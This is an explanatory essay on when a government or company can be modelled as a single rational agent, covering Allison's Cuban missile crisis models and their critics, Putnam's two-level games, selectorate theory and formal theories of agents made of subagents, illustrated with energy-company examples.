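Later researchers have corrected Allison on two points. He suggested that the Navy had failed to obey Kennedy's order to move the blockade closer to Cuba, but Dan Caldwell examined naval records in 1978 and concluded that the Navy had obeyed. Allison also wrote that Kennedy had ordered American Jupiter missiles out of Turkey before the crisis, which made their continued presence look like disobedience. Historians found that in August 1962 Kennedy had only asked what could be done to remove them.

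On 27 October, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. Only a few of the president's advisers knew about this, which supports treating the president as the decision-maker. But an analyst who inferred his preferences from the government's public refusal to trade missiles would have got them wrong.

Other evidence that emerged later strengthens Allison's case about how governments carry out decisions. On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down, but he overruled them. If he had assumed that every Soviet action was Khrushchev's choice, he would have had more reason to retaliate.

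### Do presidents have to bargain?

Krasner mainly objects that a president's officials are not independent players. The president appoints department heads, decides who can speak to him, and can change departments' budgets and tasks. Kennedy's committee of advisers included his brother and his aide Theodore Sorensen, whose loyalty was to him rather than to any department. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was less eager to use force than his generals, contrary to the slogan "where you stand depends on where you sit". Edward Rhodes tested the slogan in 1994 by asking whether American naval policy favoured aircraft, submarines or surface ships according to the background of the admiral in charge, and found little sign that it did.

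Krasner also argues that if presidents can't control the government, voters have no reason to punish them for its failures. This is a reason to want presidents to be in control, but it isn't evidence that they are. He accepts that departments sometimes make policy for themselves, and predicts that this happens when the president isn't paying attention. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, report some support from a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, who found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it.

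Bendor and Hammond ask why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. One reason is that an official may have allies in Congress who can make trouble. Another possible reason is that officials know things the president doesn't, but this need not lead to bargaining. An official who has hidden a better option is better off keeping quiet, because trying to bargain would alert the president that something was wrong.

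Bendor and Hammond also point out that officials can argue fiercely while sharing a goal. Two advisers who both want the missiles gone without a war may disagree about whether an air strike would achieve this. They are then better modelled as a team whose members hold different beliefs, and they would naturally settle the argument by persuasion rather than by exchanging favours. Bendor and Hammond find little sign in Allison's own account that Kennedy's advisers traded votes or settled on compromises.

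A model of politics inside a government should also include its hierarchy, because that affects who settles each dispute. Bendor and Hammond take an example from Warner Schilling's study of the American defence budget. Suppose a government replaces its army, navy and air force with separate commands for all-out war and limited war. The quarrel between the navy and the air force over who should deliver nuclear weapons would then take place inside one command. The air force's internal quarrel over long-range and battlefield aircraft would become a dispute between two commands, which someone higher up would have to settle. The same officers could reach different decisions under the new structure.

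### A fairer test of the rational actor model

Bendor and Hammond think Allison also made the rational actor model too weak. His version leaves out uncertainty, consequences that last for years, and other countries' reactions. It also tends to assign each action a single goal, though one agent can have several. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush had argued that the Soviet Union could not have sent the missiles to defend Cuba, because fewer and cheaper ones would have been enough, and concluded that it wanted to reduce America's lead in nuclear weapons. But defending Cuba may have made the plan more attractive even if it would not have justified so many missiles by itself.

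Including the other side's reactions changes what we should expect from a united state. Bendor and Hammond describe a simple game in which the United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles there or not. The table gives the American payoffs.

| | Missiles installed | No missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Close inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

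If the United States always inspects closely, the Soviet Union won't install missiles, and the inspections are wasted. If it always inspects casually, the Soviet Union will install them. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The Soviet Union installs missiles with a probability of 60 per cent, because close and casual inspection then have the same expected payoff for the United States, 0.2, so it has no reason to prefer either. An observer might take this erratic behaviour for a sign of quarrels in Moscow, even though each state in the game is a single rational player.

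In *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, Hoyt (2000) tries to settle the argument by proposing that the bargaining model should be useful only when a group makes the decision, no member can decide alone, and the central members disagree. The missile crisis does not meet these conditions well. Kennedy's advisers disagreed, but they could only advise. Kennedy ruled out the options he disliked and chose the form of the blockade himself. Hoyt therefore considers the crisis a poor test of the bargaining model, which might do better in a coalition cabinet whose members can bring down the government. However, Hoyt doesn't test his conditions on a set of such cases.

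### Why assume that a state is one player?

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) assumes that states are unitary and seek at least to survive. Waltz admitted that real states are not unitary, but defended the assumption as a simplification, like the profit-seeking firm in economics. He wanted to explain patterns that recur among very different states, such as forming alliances against a powerful one, and did not claim to predict each government's decisions. Alden (2017), in *Critiques of the rational actor model and foreign policy decision making*, reports John Mearsheimer's objection that Waltz's theory becomes inconsistent if it does not explain how states choose.

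Waltz also thought competition puts pressure on states, because those that neglect their security suffer and others copy the successful ones. This resembles Friedman's argument that unprofitable firms close, but states face weaker pressure than firms. Conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945, so a badly divided government can last a long time.

James Fearon argued in 1998 that we can't tell whether domestic politics explains a policy without first specifying what a unitary rational state would have done. On his narrower definition of a domestic explanation, domestic politics matters when it leads a state to a worse policy than such a state would have chosen. On his broader definition, it matters whenever states act differently because of their institutions, culture, economies or leaders' goals, not just because of their relative power.

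Suppose a democracy avoids a war because its voters would bear the burden, while a dictatorship of equal strength fights. This is a domestic explanation in the broader sense, but not in the narrower sense if each state does what a single agent with its goals would do. War doesn't prove that a government is divided either. Fearon showed in 1995 that two unitary states may fight, even though both would prefer a peaceful bargain, if each has reason to exaggerate its strength or can't trust the other to keep its word.

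### Negotiating abroad and at home

In 1988 Robert Putnam proposed a model that keeps a single negotiator for each state but gives her a second game at home. She bargains with a foreign government, and then a parliament, a cabinet or the voters must accept the result. Alden says the two settings have different rules, because there is a recognised authority at home but none between states. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that a home constituency would accept. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

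Suppose the state that owns our energy company negotiates with a neighbour about a shared power line worth 100 million. If the home parliament insists on at least 30 million and the neighbour on at least 40, the home state's share must be between 30 and 60. If the negotiators agree on the midpoint, it gets 45. If the home parliament instead insists on at least 50, the range shrinks to 50–60 and the home state gets 55. The home state gains 10 million because its negotiator can truthfully say that parliament would reject anything less than 50.

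The danger is that the neighbour may face a strict parliament too. Suppose its minimum is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 60, and the negotiators learn it only when the talks begin. The table shows what the home state receives, counting no deal as zero.

| Home parliament's minimum | Neighbour needs 20 | Neighbour needs 40 | Neighbour needs 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 45 |
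| 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 50 | 65 | 55 | No deal | 40 |

Raising the minimum from 30 to 40 helps in every case. Raising it to 50 brings better terms when the two sides agree, but there is now a one-in-three chance that they won't, so the average result falls.

If the smallest share parliament will accept is fixed and everyone knows it, we can still treat the home state as one agent that refuses any smaller share. The simplification fails if the negotiator misjudges parliament and signs a treaty that it rejects, as the United States Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles after President Wilson helped negotiate it. Putnam distinguished this involuntary defection from deliberate cheating. A foreign government that treats the state as one player can't tell the two apart, even though a promise to try again is more credible from a negotiator who lost a vote than from one who never meant to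 keep her word.

Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. He argued that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority within each government already wanted what the other country was demanding. Foreign pressure strengthened these minorities. A one-agent model with fixed preferences would count each concession as a loss to the country that made it, and would leave out the officials who welcomed it. But Putnam chose the case to develop his theory, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

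### Leaders who want to stay in office

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), treats the leader as the agent and assumes that she mainly wants to keep her job. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support she needs. In a democracy the coalition may include millions of voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers.

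Suppose a leader has 100 million to spend. She can build flood defences worth 1,000 to every citizen, or divide the money among her coalition. A coalition of 10,000 would prefer the money, since each member would receive 10,000, but a coalition of a million would prefer the flood defences, since each member would receive only 100. Once the coalition has more than 100,000 members, even a leader who cares only about herself will please her supporters more by protecting the whole country.

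The size of the selectorate matters because supporters consider what would happen if they backed a rival. If the rival needs 10,000 supporters and could draw them from a selectorate of 20,000, a member who switches sides has about an even chance of a place in the new coalition. If the selectorate has a million members, her chance is about 1 per cent, so she is likely to stay loyal and the leader can keep more of the money. The theory also predicts that a leader with a large coalition will choose wars more carefully and put more effort into winning them, because she can't easily pay her supporters to forgive a defeat.

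On this account a state may act consistently without pursuing anything we would call the national interest. An analyst who models it as one agent should ask whom the leader needs to please, and expect the state's goals to change if that coalition grows or shrinks. The evidence is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the original statistical results depended on a faulty way of separating the coalition's size from other features of democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues reanalysed the data in reply and still found support for the theory.

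### What happens when a leader dies?

If a state's goals are largely its leader's, a new leader should make a difference. Countries often replace leaders when the economy is already changing, so simply comparing leaders can't show this. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents since the Second World War, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

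Jones and Olken found in 2005 that countries' growth rates changed more after a leader died in office than chance would explain, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better (a typical difference between leaders) would raise annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strong in autocracies, especially where no party or legislature limited the leader's power, but they found no clear effect in democracies.

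This differs from what Fee and his colleagues found in companies, whose policies changed no more than usual after a chief executive died. One possible reason is that a company's board survives its chief executive and can look for a similar successor, whereas an autocrat may have no such body above him. A model of an autocracy should therefore usually specify which ruler it describes, because a one-agent model could fit the country well under one leader and badly under the next.

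But growth is only indirect evidence about foreign policy. In a 2009 study, Jones and Olken compared assassinations that succeeded with attempts that failed, often by luck. Countries were more likely to move towards democracy after the killing of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. The results for war were weaker and depended on how intense the fighting already was.

### When is one player enough?

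The best-supported condition for treating a state as one player is that someone at the top has both the authority and the time to decide. Kohl's study, the missile crisis and the deaths of autocrats all support this, though the first two concern only American presidents and the third mainly concerns economic growth. When several people share the authority, how they decide matters as well as what they want. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 crisis-bargaining experiment, teams whose members had the same payoffs behaved differently under different voting rules.

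Time pressure can make the one-player model fit better or worse. An emergency brings an issue to the leader's attention, but it also leaves her less time to question the options that officials offer. Krasner concedes this about the Air Force's plans in 1962. Allison gives a more serious example from 1914, when, by his account, the Russian army could offer the Tsar only full mobilisation or none. The evidence comes mostly from famous crises, which scholars chose because they were unusual, so we don't know which effect is more common.

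A one-player model should also work when every faction has the same stake in the outcome. If all the officials rank the options in the same order, their relative power doesn't matter. Thomas Schelling's theory of nuclear deterrence relies on something close to this. If both countries could still retaliate after being attacked, no faction in either should want to strike first, so an analyst need not know who is in charge. This condition follows from theory, and researchers have rarely tested it separately because it is hard to measure what each faction wants before a decision. Shared stakes don't guarantee good judgment, since groups in experiments showed hawkish biases about as often as individuals did.

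Even a united leadership depends on other people to carry out its decisions. Krasner finds Allison convincing only on this point. During the missile crisis, an American U-2 accidentally strayed over Siberia while Kennedy was trying to control every detail, and the Soviet officers who shot down another over Cuba acted on their own judgment. Orders can also change as they pass through layers of command, as they do in companies. This evidence comes from individual cases, so we can't tell from it how often such failures happen. An analyst could reasonably model a government as one player to predict whether it will announce a blockade, but may still need to include the navy as a separate player to predict what happens when the first ship arrives.

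## Which entities should an analyst put in the model, and what do they want?

An analyst has to choose her question before she chooses the entities, because she may need one model to predict what a government will announce and another to predict what its ships will do. Lake and Powell (1999), in *Strategic Choice and International Relations*, recommend this order. They start from an interaction, such as a trade dispute or a military crisis, instead of assuming that the actors are states. Whether to model states, ministries, firms or individuals is then a practical matter that depends on what the analyst wants to explain.

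### A procedure

We can turn this advice into four steps.

1. State the decision to predict or influence, and the period.
2. List everyone who could change the outcome.
3. Ask whether the outcome would differ if power moved from one of them to another.
4. Start with the coarsest model that covers the decision, and split an entity only where the split changes the answer.

The list in the second step should be based on real power, which can differ a good deal from job titles. *The Challenge for the Political Analyst* (Petersen, 2003), which draws on three decades of political analysis at the CIA, notes that Deng Xiaoping's only title at one point was honorary chairman of China's bridge association.

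*Units of Action* works through an example of the fourth step, in which a government agency sues a company. At first the analyst models only the agency and the company. If the company blackmails the head of the agency into obstructing the case, the analyst splits the agency into its head and the investigating team, but leaves the company whole. If the agency finds out and pursues the culprits, the analyst splits the company into the vice-president who ran the scheme and his informant, but never has to model the other employees.

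The post's rule is to split an entity when the current model misses a detail that matters. This is easy to apply once the blackmail has come to light, but a forecaster has to decide earlier, and the third step helps her do so. If the head could stop the case and the investigators would rather continue, the result depends on which of them prevails. She should model the head and the investigators separately as soon as someone could realistically put pressure on the head.

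Lake and Powell also make what they call a methodological bet that interactions at one level combine in an orderly way into interactions at the next. The bet fails when majorities on a board prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the outcome then depends on the order of the votes, and the analyst has to include whoever sets that order.

### Three questions about one company

Suppose the government taxes fuel, and an analyst wants to know which existing plants an energy company will run next month. A unit of electricity costs 35 from coal and 40 from gas. The tax adds 10 to the cost of coal power and 4 to gas, so coal now costs 45 and gas 44, and a company that keeps its costs down will switch to gas. If both of the company's divisions want to run the cheapest safe plants, shifting authority between them doesn't change which plants run, and one agent is enough. One agent would not be enough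 if the head of production received a bonus for burning coal, or if the question were what the company will build over the next decade.

Now suppose the ministry dismisses the chief executive, who gave the production division 70 per cent of the weight in building decisions. With the divisions' scores from our first example, the company was going to build two plants. A successor who weighs the divisions equally will build one, and a successor who gives production 30 per cent will build none. The analyst therefore needs to model the ministry as well as the two divisions, because the ministry's reason for the dismissal is a clue to whom it will appoint.

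The third question is whether the company will keep a promise to heat a nearby town at a fixed price for ten years. Suppose it could gain 50 million by breaking the promise. If a court would fine it 80 million, anyone in charge who cares about the company's money will keep the promise, so the analyst can treat the company as one agent facing a court. If the fine is only 30 million, the answer depends on who is in charge. Suppose three ministers will hold office in turn over the ten years, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of honouring the promise. The chance that the company keeps it for all ten years is then only 51 per cent, however sincere today's managers are.

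| Question | Period | Entities to model |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants will it run after the tax? | A month | The company |
| How many plants will it build after the dismissal? | A few years | The ministry and both divisions |
| Will it keep its promise, if the fine is large? | Ten years | The company and the court |
| Will it keep its promise, if the fine is small? | Ten years | The court and each successive minister |

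A model that covers a longer period doesn't always need more entities. The ten-year promise with a large fine needs fewer entities than the building plans for the next few years, because the fine gives every possible leader the same reason to act.

### Working out what an entity wants

Nobody can observe wants directly. Wikisum's *Frieden*, a set of anonymous student notes, summarises the political scientist Jeffry Frieden's distinction between preferences and strategies. A strategy is a way of getting the best available outcome given the obstacles and what others want, so an actor's choices reflect more than its preferences. For example, a production division that wants two plants will ask for four if it knows that the ministry halves every request. An analyst who took the request at face value would think the division wanted four, and would be puzzled when it asked for only two after the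 ministry stopped halving requests.

Official statements are the easiest evidence to find, but people write them to suit an audience. The energy company will tell its regulator that safety comes first whether or not it does. A statement is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when the head of production tells the board that one of his plants should close.

Pay and promotion rules show what people stand to gain, and an analyst can study them before anyone makes a decision. But people care about things besides pay, and a rule may not reflect the wishes of the person who wrote it. For example, an owner who wants only profit may reward her manager for sales in order to influence a rival.

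The choices an organisation made when something was at stake are evidence of what it wants, but they also depend on what was possible. A company that has built five gas plants in a row may prefer gas, or it may have wanted wind farms that the grid could not connect.

Spending is harder to fake than speech, since the company can't spend the same money twice. However, the company doesn't control much of its budget. If it spends 100 million a year on safety and the law requires 95 million, only the remaining 5 million is good evidence of how highly it values safety. Spending could also rise only because inspectors have become more expensive.

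These kinds of evidence mislead in different ways, so a conclusion is more reliable when several of them support it. The analyst can also infer what the company wants from its earlier decisions and check whether those wants predict its later ones. If they don't, Lake and Powell try not to conclude that what the company wants has changed unless a theory accounts for the change. They would first check whether the company's options or information had changed, or whether it had come to expect others to act differently.

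### Prediction, bargaining and moral concern

A goal that helps an analyst predict an organisation's behaviour may be no use in negotiating with it. In our budget game, an analyst could forecast the company's size quite well by assuming that it wants to grow, although its growth is only a by-product of inflated budget requests. But a turbine supplier who offered faster growth in return for a higher price might find that nobody at the company valued the offer.

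To bargain with an organisation, we need to know who can commit it and what that person wants. The head of production may sincerely promise to buy turbines for ten years, but the supplier can't rely on that promise if the board can cancel the order. As in Putnam's two-level games, whoever signs must also satisfy the people who could reject the deal. So a supplier might reasonably model the company as one agent when forecasting its demand for turbines, but as a list of named people when trying to sell to it.

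Moral judgements may require yet another list of entities. The ministry can use a one-agent model to predict that the company will respond to a subsidy cut by closing a plant. But to judge whether the cut is fair, the ministry also has to consider the workers who would lose their jobs and the residents who would breathe cleaner air, even though neither group affects the prediction.

### What each mistake costs

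An analyst who models several factions as one agent will overlook possible allies. Suppose a town wants a company to fit better filters to a plant. If the town council sees the company as a single opponent that dislikes spending money, it may offer to pay half the cost. That offer would be unnecessary if the company's safety division already wanted the filters and needed only an independent report to win the argument. The council may also misread a broken promise, thinking that the company lied or changed its mind when the manager who made the promise has lost power.

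Dividing an organisation into too many agents can hide aims that outlast the people who hold office. Petersen thinks senior policymakers are prone to this error. They see politics as people making deals, and believe that their counterparts in France or China act, rather than the countries themselves. He argues that they give too little weight to history and to larger political, economic and social forces. In the supermarket study described earlier, someone who modelled each shop's manager separately would have had trouble explaining why shops changed their prices when they changed owners.

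An analyst who models only individuals may also misjudge how an organisation will respond to an attack. *Units of Action* compares blackmailing the head of the FBI with blackmailing a private witness in the same investigation. Each crime targets one person, but the first is also an attack on the agency and would have far more serious consequences if discovered.

A divided model can also fit any behaviour. Suppose an analyst says that a company's production department wants to build and its safety department doesn't, but decides which was more powerful only after seeing the result. She can then explain either outcome by saying that the more powerful department won. To predict the outcome, she has to estimate the balance of power beforehand, from other evidence.

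### How far to divide

Individual people have conflicting desires too, so an analyst could keep dividing them into smaller agents indefinitely. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. Using weighted geometric averaging to combine subagents, the method Dietrich recommended for combining beliefs, they prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of subagents, all different from one another and from the whole. They developed the theory for AI systems, but it covers anything that fits their definition of an agent.

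For example, suppose the energy company is equally likely to choose gas, nuclear or wind for its next plant. Here are two ways to split it into a pair of subagents with equal weight.

| | Gas | Nuclear | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split, subagent A | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| First split, subagent B | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| Second split, subagent A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second split, subagent B | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

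For each fuel, the product of the two subagents' probabilities is 4/49 in the first split and 1/10 in the second. Both pairs therefore combine into a company that gives each fuel a probability of one third. In the first split, supporters of gas disagree with supporters of wind. In the second, the opponents of gas don't care which of the other two fuels replaces it. We can't tell from the company's probabilities which description is right, or whether either is.

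The analyst can even start with a faction she has invented. Lee and colleagues prove that, whatever subagents she starts with, she can add two or more others so that the whole set together matches the agent's behaviour. They say that the subagents in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable part of a real system.

So an analyst who splits an organisation into several agents needs evidence besides the behaviour the split is meant to explain. For a company, this could be separate budgets, different pay rules, information that only one office has, or minutes that record the same people disagreeing year after year. Better still, the analyst can see what happens when one part gains or loses power. If the ministry dismisses the supposed supporters of wind and the company's choices stay the same, she has good reason to drop them from the model.

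How far an analyst divides an organisation into subagents can also change what the model predicts. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent may gain by joining a larger group while one of its subagents loses. An analyst who models the energy company as one agent might correctly conclude that it would benefit from a merger, but fail to predict that its safety division would fight the merger.

An analyst also needs evidence to treat a group as one agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency for living and artificial systems, argues that complex collective behaviour doesn't establish that a collective is an agent. The evidence has to come from the level of the collective. Among other things, the collective must have its own standard of what keeps it going, and its control over its behaviour must amount to more than its members' separate agency. Jørgensen and colleagues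 require less. Under their definition, a group can count as one agent if it responds to interventions as a single agent would.

### One person, several agents

A company's head of production may act for his division in the budget round, for the whole company in a negotiation with suppliers, and for his family when he asks for a rise. A model that assigns him permanently to one agent will be wrong some of the time. *Agency Equilibrium* (Newton, 2019) extends game theory to cases like this, in which one person can belong to several agents and the players may not know which agents are acting. In any given situation, each person acts as part of exactly one agent, which may be that person alone or a group. The paper adapts Nash equilibrium so that each agent makes its best choice given its uncertainty about who its opponents are.

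One of Newton's applications is a market where some firms may have formed a secret cartel. We can use the figures from our earlier market, where the price is 60 minus total output and each unit costs 30 to make. Three firms that all know they are competing separately will produce 7.5 units each. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that no firms have colluded, and a one-in-four chance of a cartel between each of the three possible pairs. A firm outside any cartel then thinks the other two are equally likely to be colluding or competing.

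A cartel restricts its output to keep the price up, which gives an outsider a reason to produce more. In equilibrium, a firm acting alone produces about 8.2 units. If there is no cartel, all three firms produce this amount, so total output is about 24.5 and the price is about 35.5. If the firms knew there was no cartel, output would be 22.5 and the price 37.5. The possibility of a cartel therefore lowers the price even when none exists. An economist who correctly counted three separate firms, but assumed that the firms knew this too, would predict too high a price.

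Uncertainty about who is acting together can also help people coordinate. Suppose the company has three divisions, and each gets 2 if it adopts a new computer system along with at least one other division, 1 if it keeps the old system along with at least one other, and nothing otherwise. All three could remain stuck with the old system. But suppose each division thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other two have agreed to choose together, in which case they would choose the new system. Adopting it is then worth at least 0.8 on average, while keeping the old one is worth at most 0.6. All three divisions therefore adopt the new system, even if no two of them have made such an agreement.

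### Combining agents into a larger one

Newton's model specifies which groups can act together. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a way to describe how an agent relates to its parts. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each thing an agent can do, a column for each possible state of its surroundings, and the resulting outcome in each cell.

Suppose the production division can build or wait, the safety division can approve or object, and demand can be high or low. The company has four joint choices and faces two levels of demand, so its table has four rows and two columns. For production alone, safety's decision is part of the environment, so production's table has two rows and four columns, with the same eight outcomes. To combine the divisions into one agent, we move safety's decision from the columns to the rows. The company then has options that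 neither division has alone, such as building with approval.

In this framework, subagents include members of a team and agents that have made a commitment. If the company promises never to build over an objection, it loses one of its four rows, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat the company after the promise as a subagent of the company before it. They prove that we can get from an agent to any of its subagents in two steps. First the larger agent gives up some options (or none), and then we treat the rest of the team as part of the surroundings.

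The framework doesn't yet include probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave a theory of utility to later work. The energy company's table shows what the company could do before and after its promise, but not whether it wants to build or whether the next chief executive will restore the row the promise removed.

### Is there a theory for both levels at once?

The procedure above lets an analyst switch between a model of the company and a model of its divisions. Sometimes she needs both, for example when a company tries to make its employees more loyal and they resist. Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that we lack a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. He wants one that describes the whole and its parts as the same type of thing, represents the goals and beliefs of both, and can express conflicts between them, including cases where the whole gains power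 in ways that harm its members. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails the first requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Kulveit thinks Cartesian frames come close but are better suited to actions than to beliefs and goals.

One commenter on his post suggests a test of whether a group acts with a purpose. A choice passes if some set of beliefs and some utility function would make it better than every alternative. Suppose two inspectors each toss a coin to decide which of two plants to visit. Each could have a good reason, such as wanting the other not to guess her choice. But a single agent in charge of both inspectors could order whichever combination of visits it preferred, so tossing two coins would never be its one best choice, and the pair fails the test.

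Kulveit finds active inference more promising. This theory from neuroscience treats goals as a kind of belief, which an agent acts to make true. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes conditions under which several such agents can count as one larger agent of the same type. The channels through which members influence each other become internal to the larger agent, and their channels to the outside world become its senses and means of action. In the energy company, memos between divisions would be internal, market reports would serve as senses, and electricity sales would be actions. The boundary is harder to draw if the safety division also talks privately to the regulator.

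Richard Ngo, who also worked on the theorem about splitting agents, starts instead from an agent's goals. In *Coalitional agency*, he treats them as subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal has to bargain with the rest. Outside incentives matter mainly because they strengthen some goals' bargaining positions or make agreements easier to enforce. Ngo is mostly interested in AI, but he thinks companies and countries can work similarly. His example is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against the benefits of central power ever since.

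This would explain why a weak division sometimes keeps influence it won long ago. If the safety division obtained a veto when the energy company was founded, later chief executives may respect it even though they could now abolish it. Ngo suggests that such agreements might hold without enforcement because a leader who breaks her predecessors' commitments gives her successors less reason to keep hers. He calls the proposal speculative and vague, and it doesn't yet make predictions an analyst could test.

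Ngo also raises an objection to his own idea. Letting many subagents have a say in every decision seems likely to break down the divisions between an organisation's parts, and the economist Robin Hanson has written about organisations that decay for this reason. If ten offices must all agree to a proposal, and each independently approves 90 per cent of the sound ones, the company will carry out only 35 per cent of its sound proposals. One commenter replies that subagents shut out of a decision may look for ways around the rules, while those with a say can negotiate a compromise.

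Ngo suggests two remedies. One is to give each subagent a clearly defined area of authority, so that the safety division decides on inspections but not on advertising. The other is to reorganise the subagents from time to time, as companies do with their departments. But if the chief executive imposes the new structure, the safety division may suspect that she wants to weaken it, and resist even a change that would help it.
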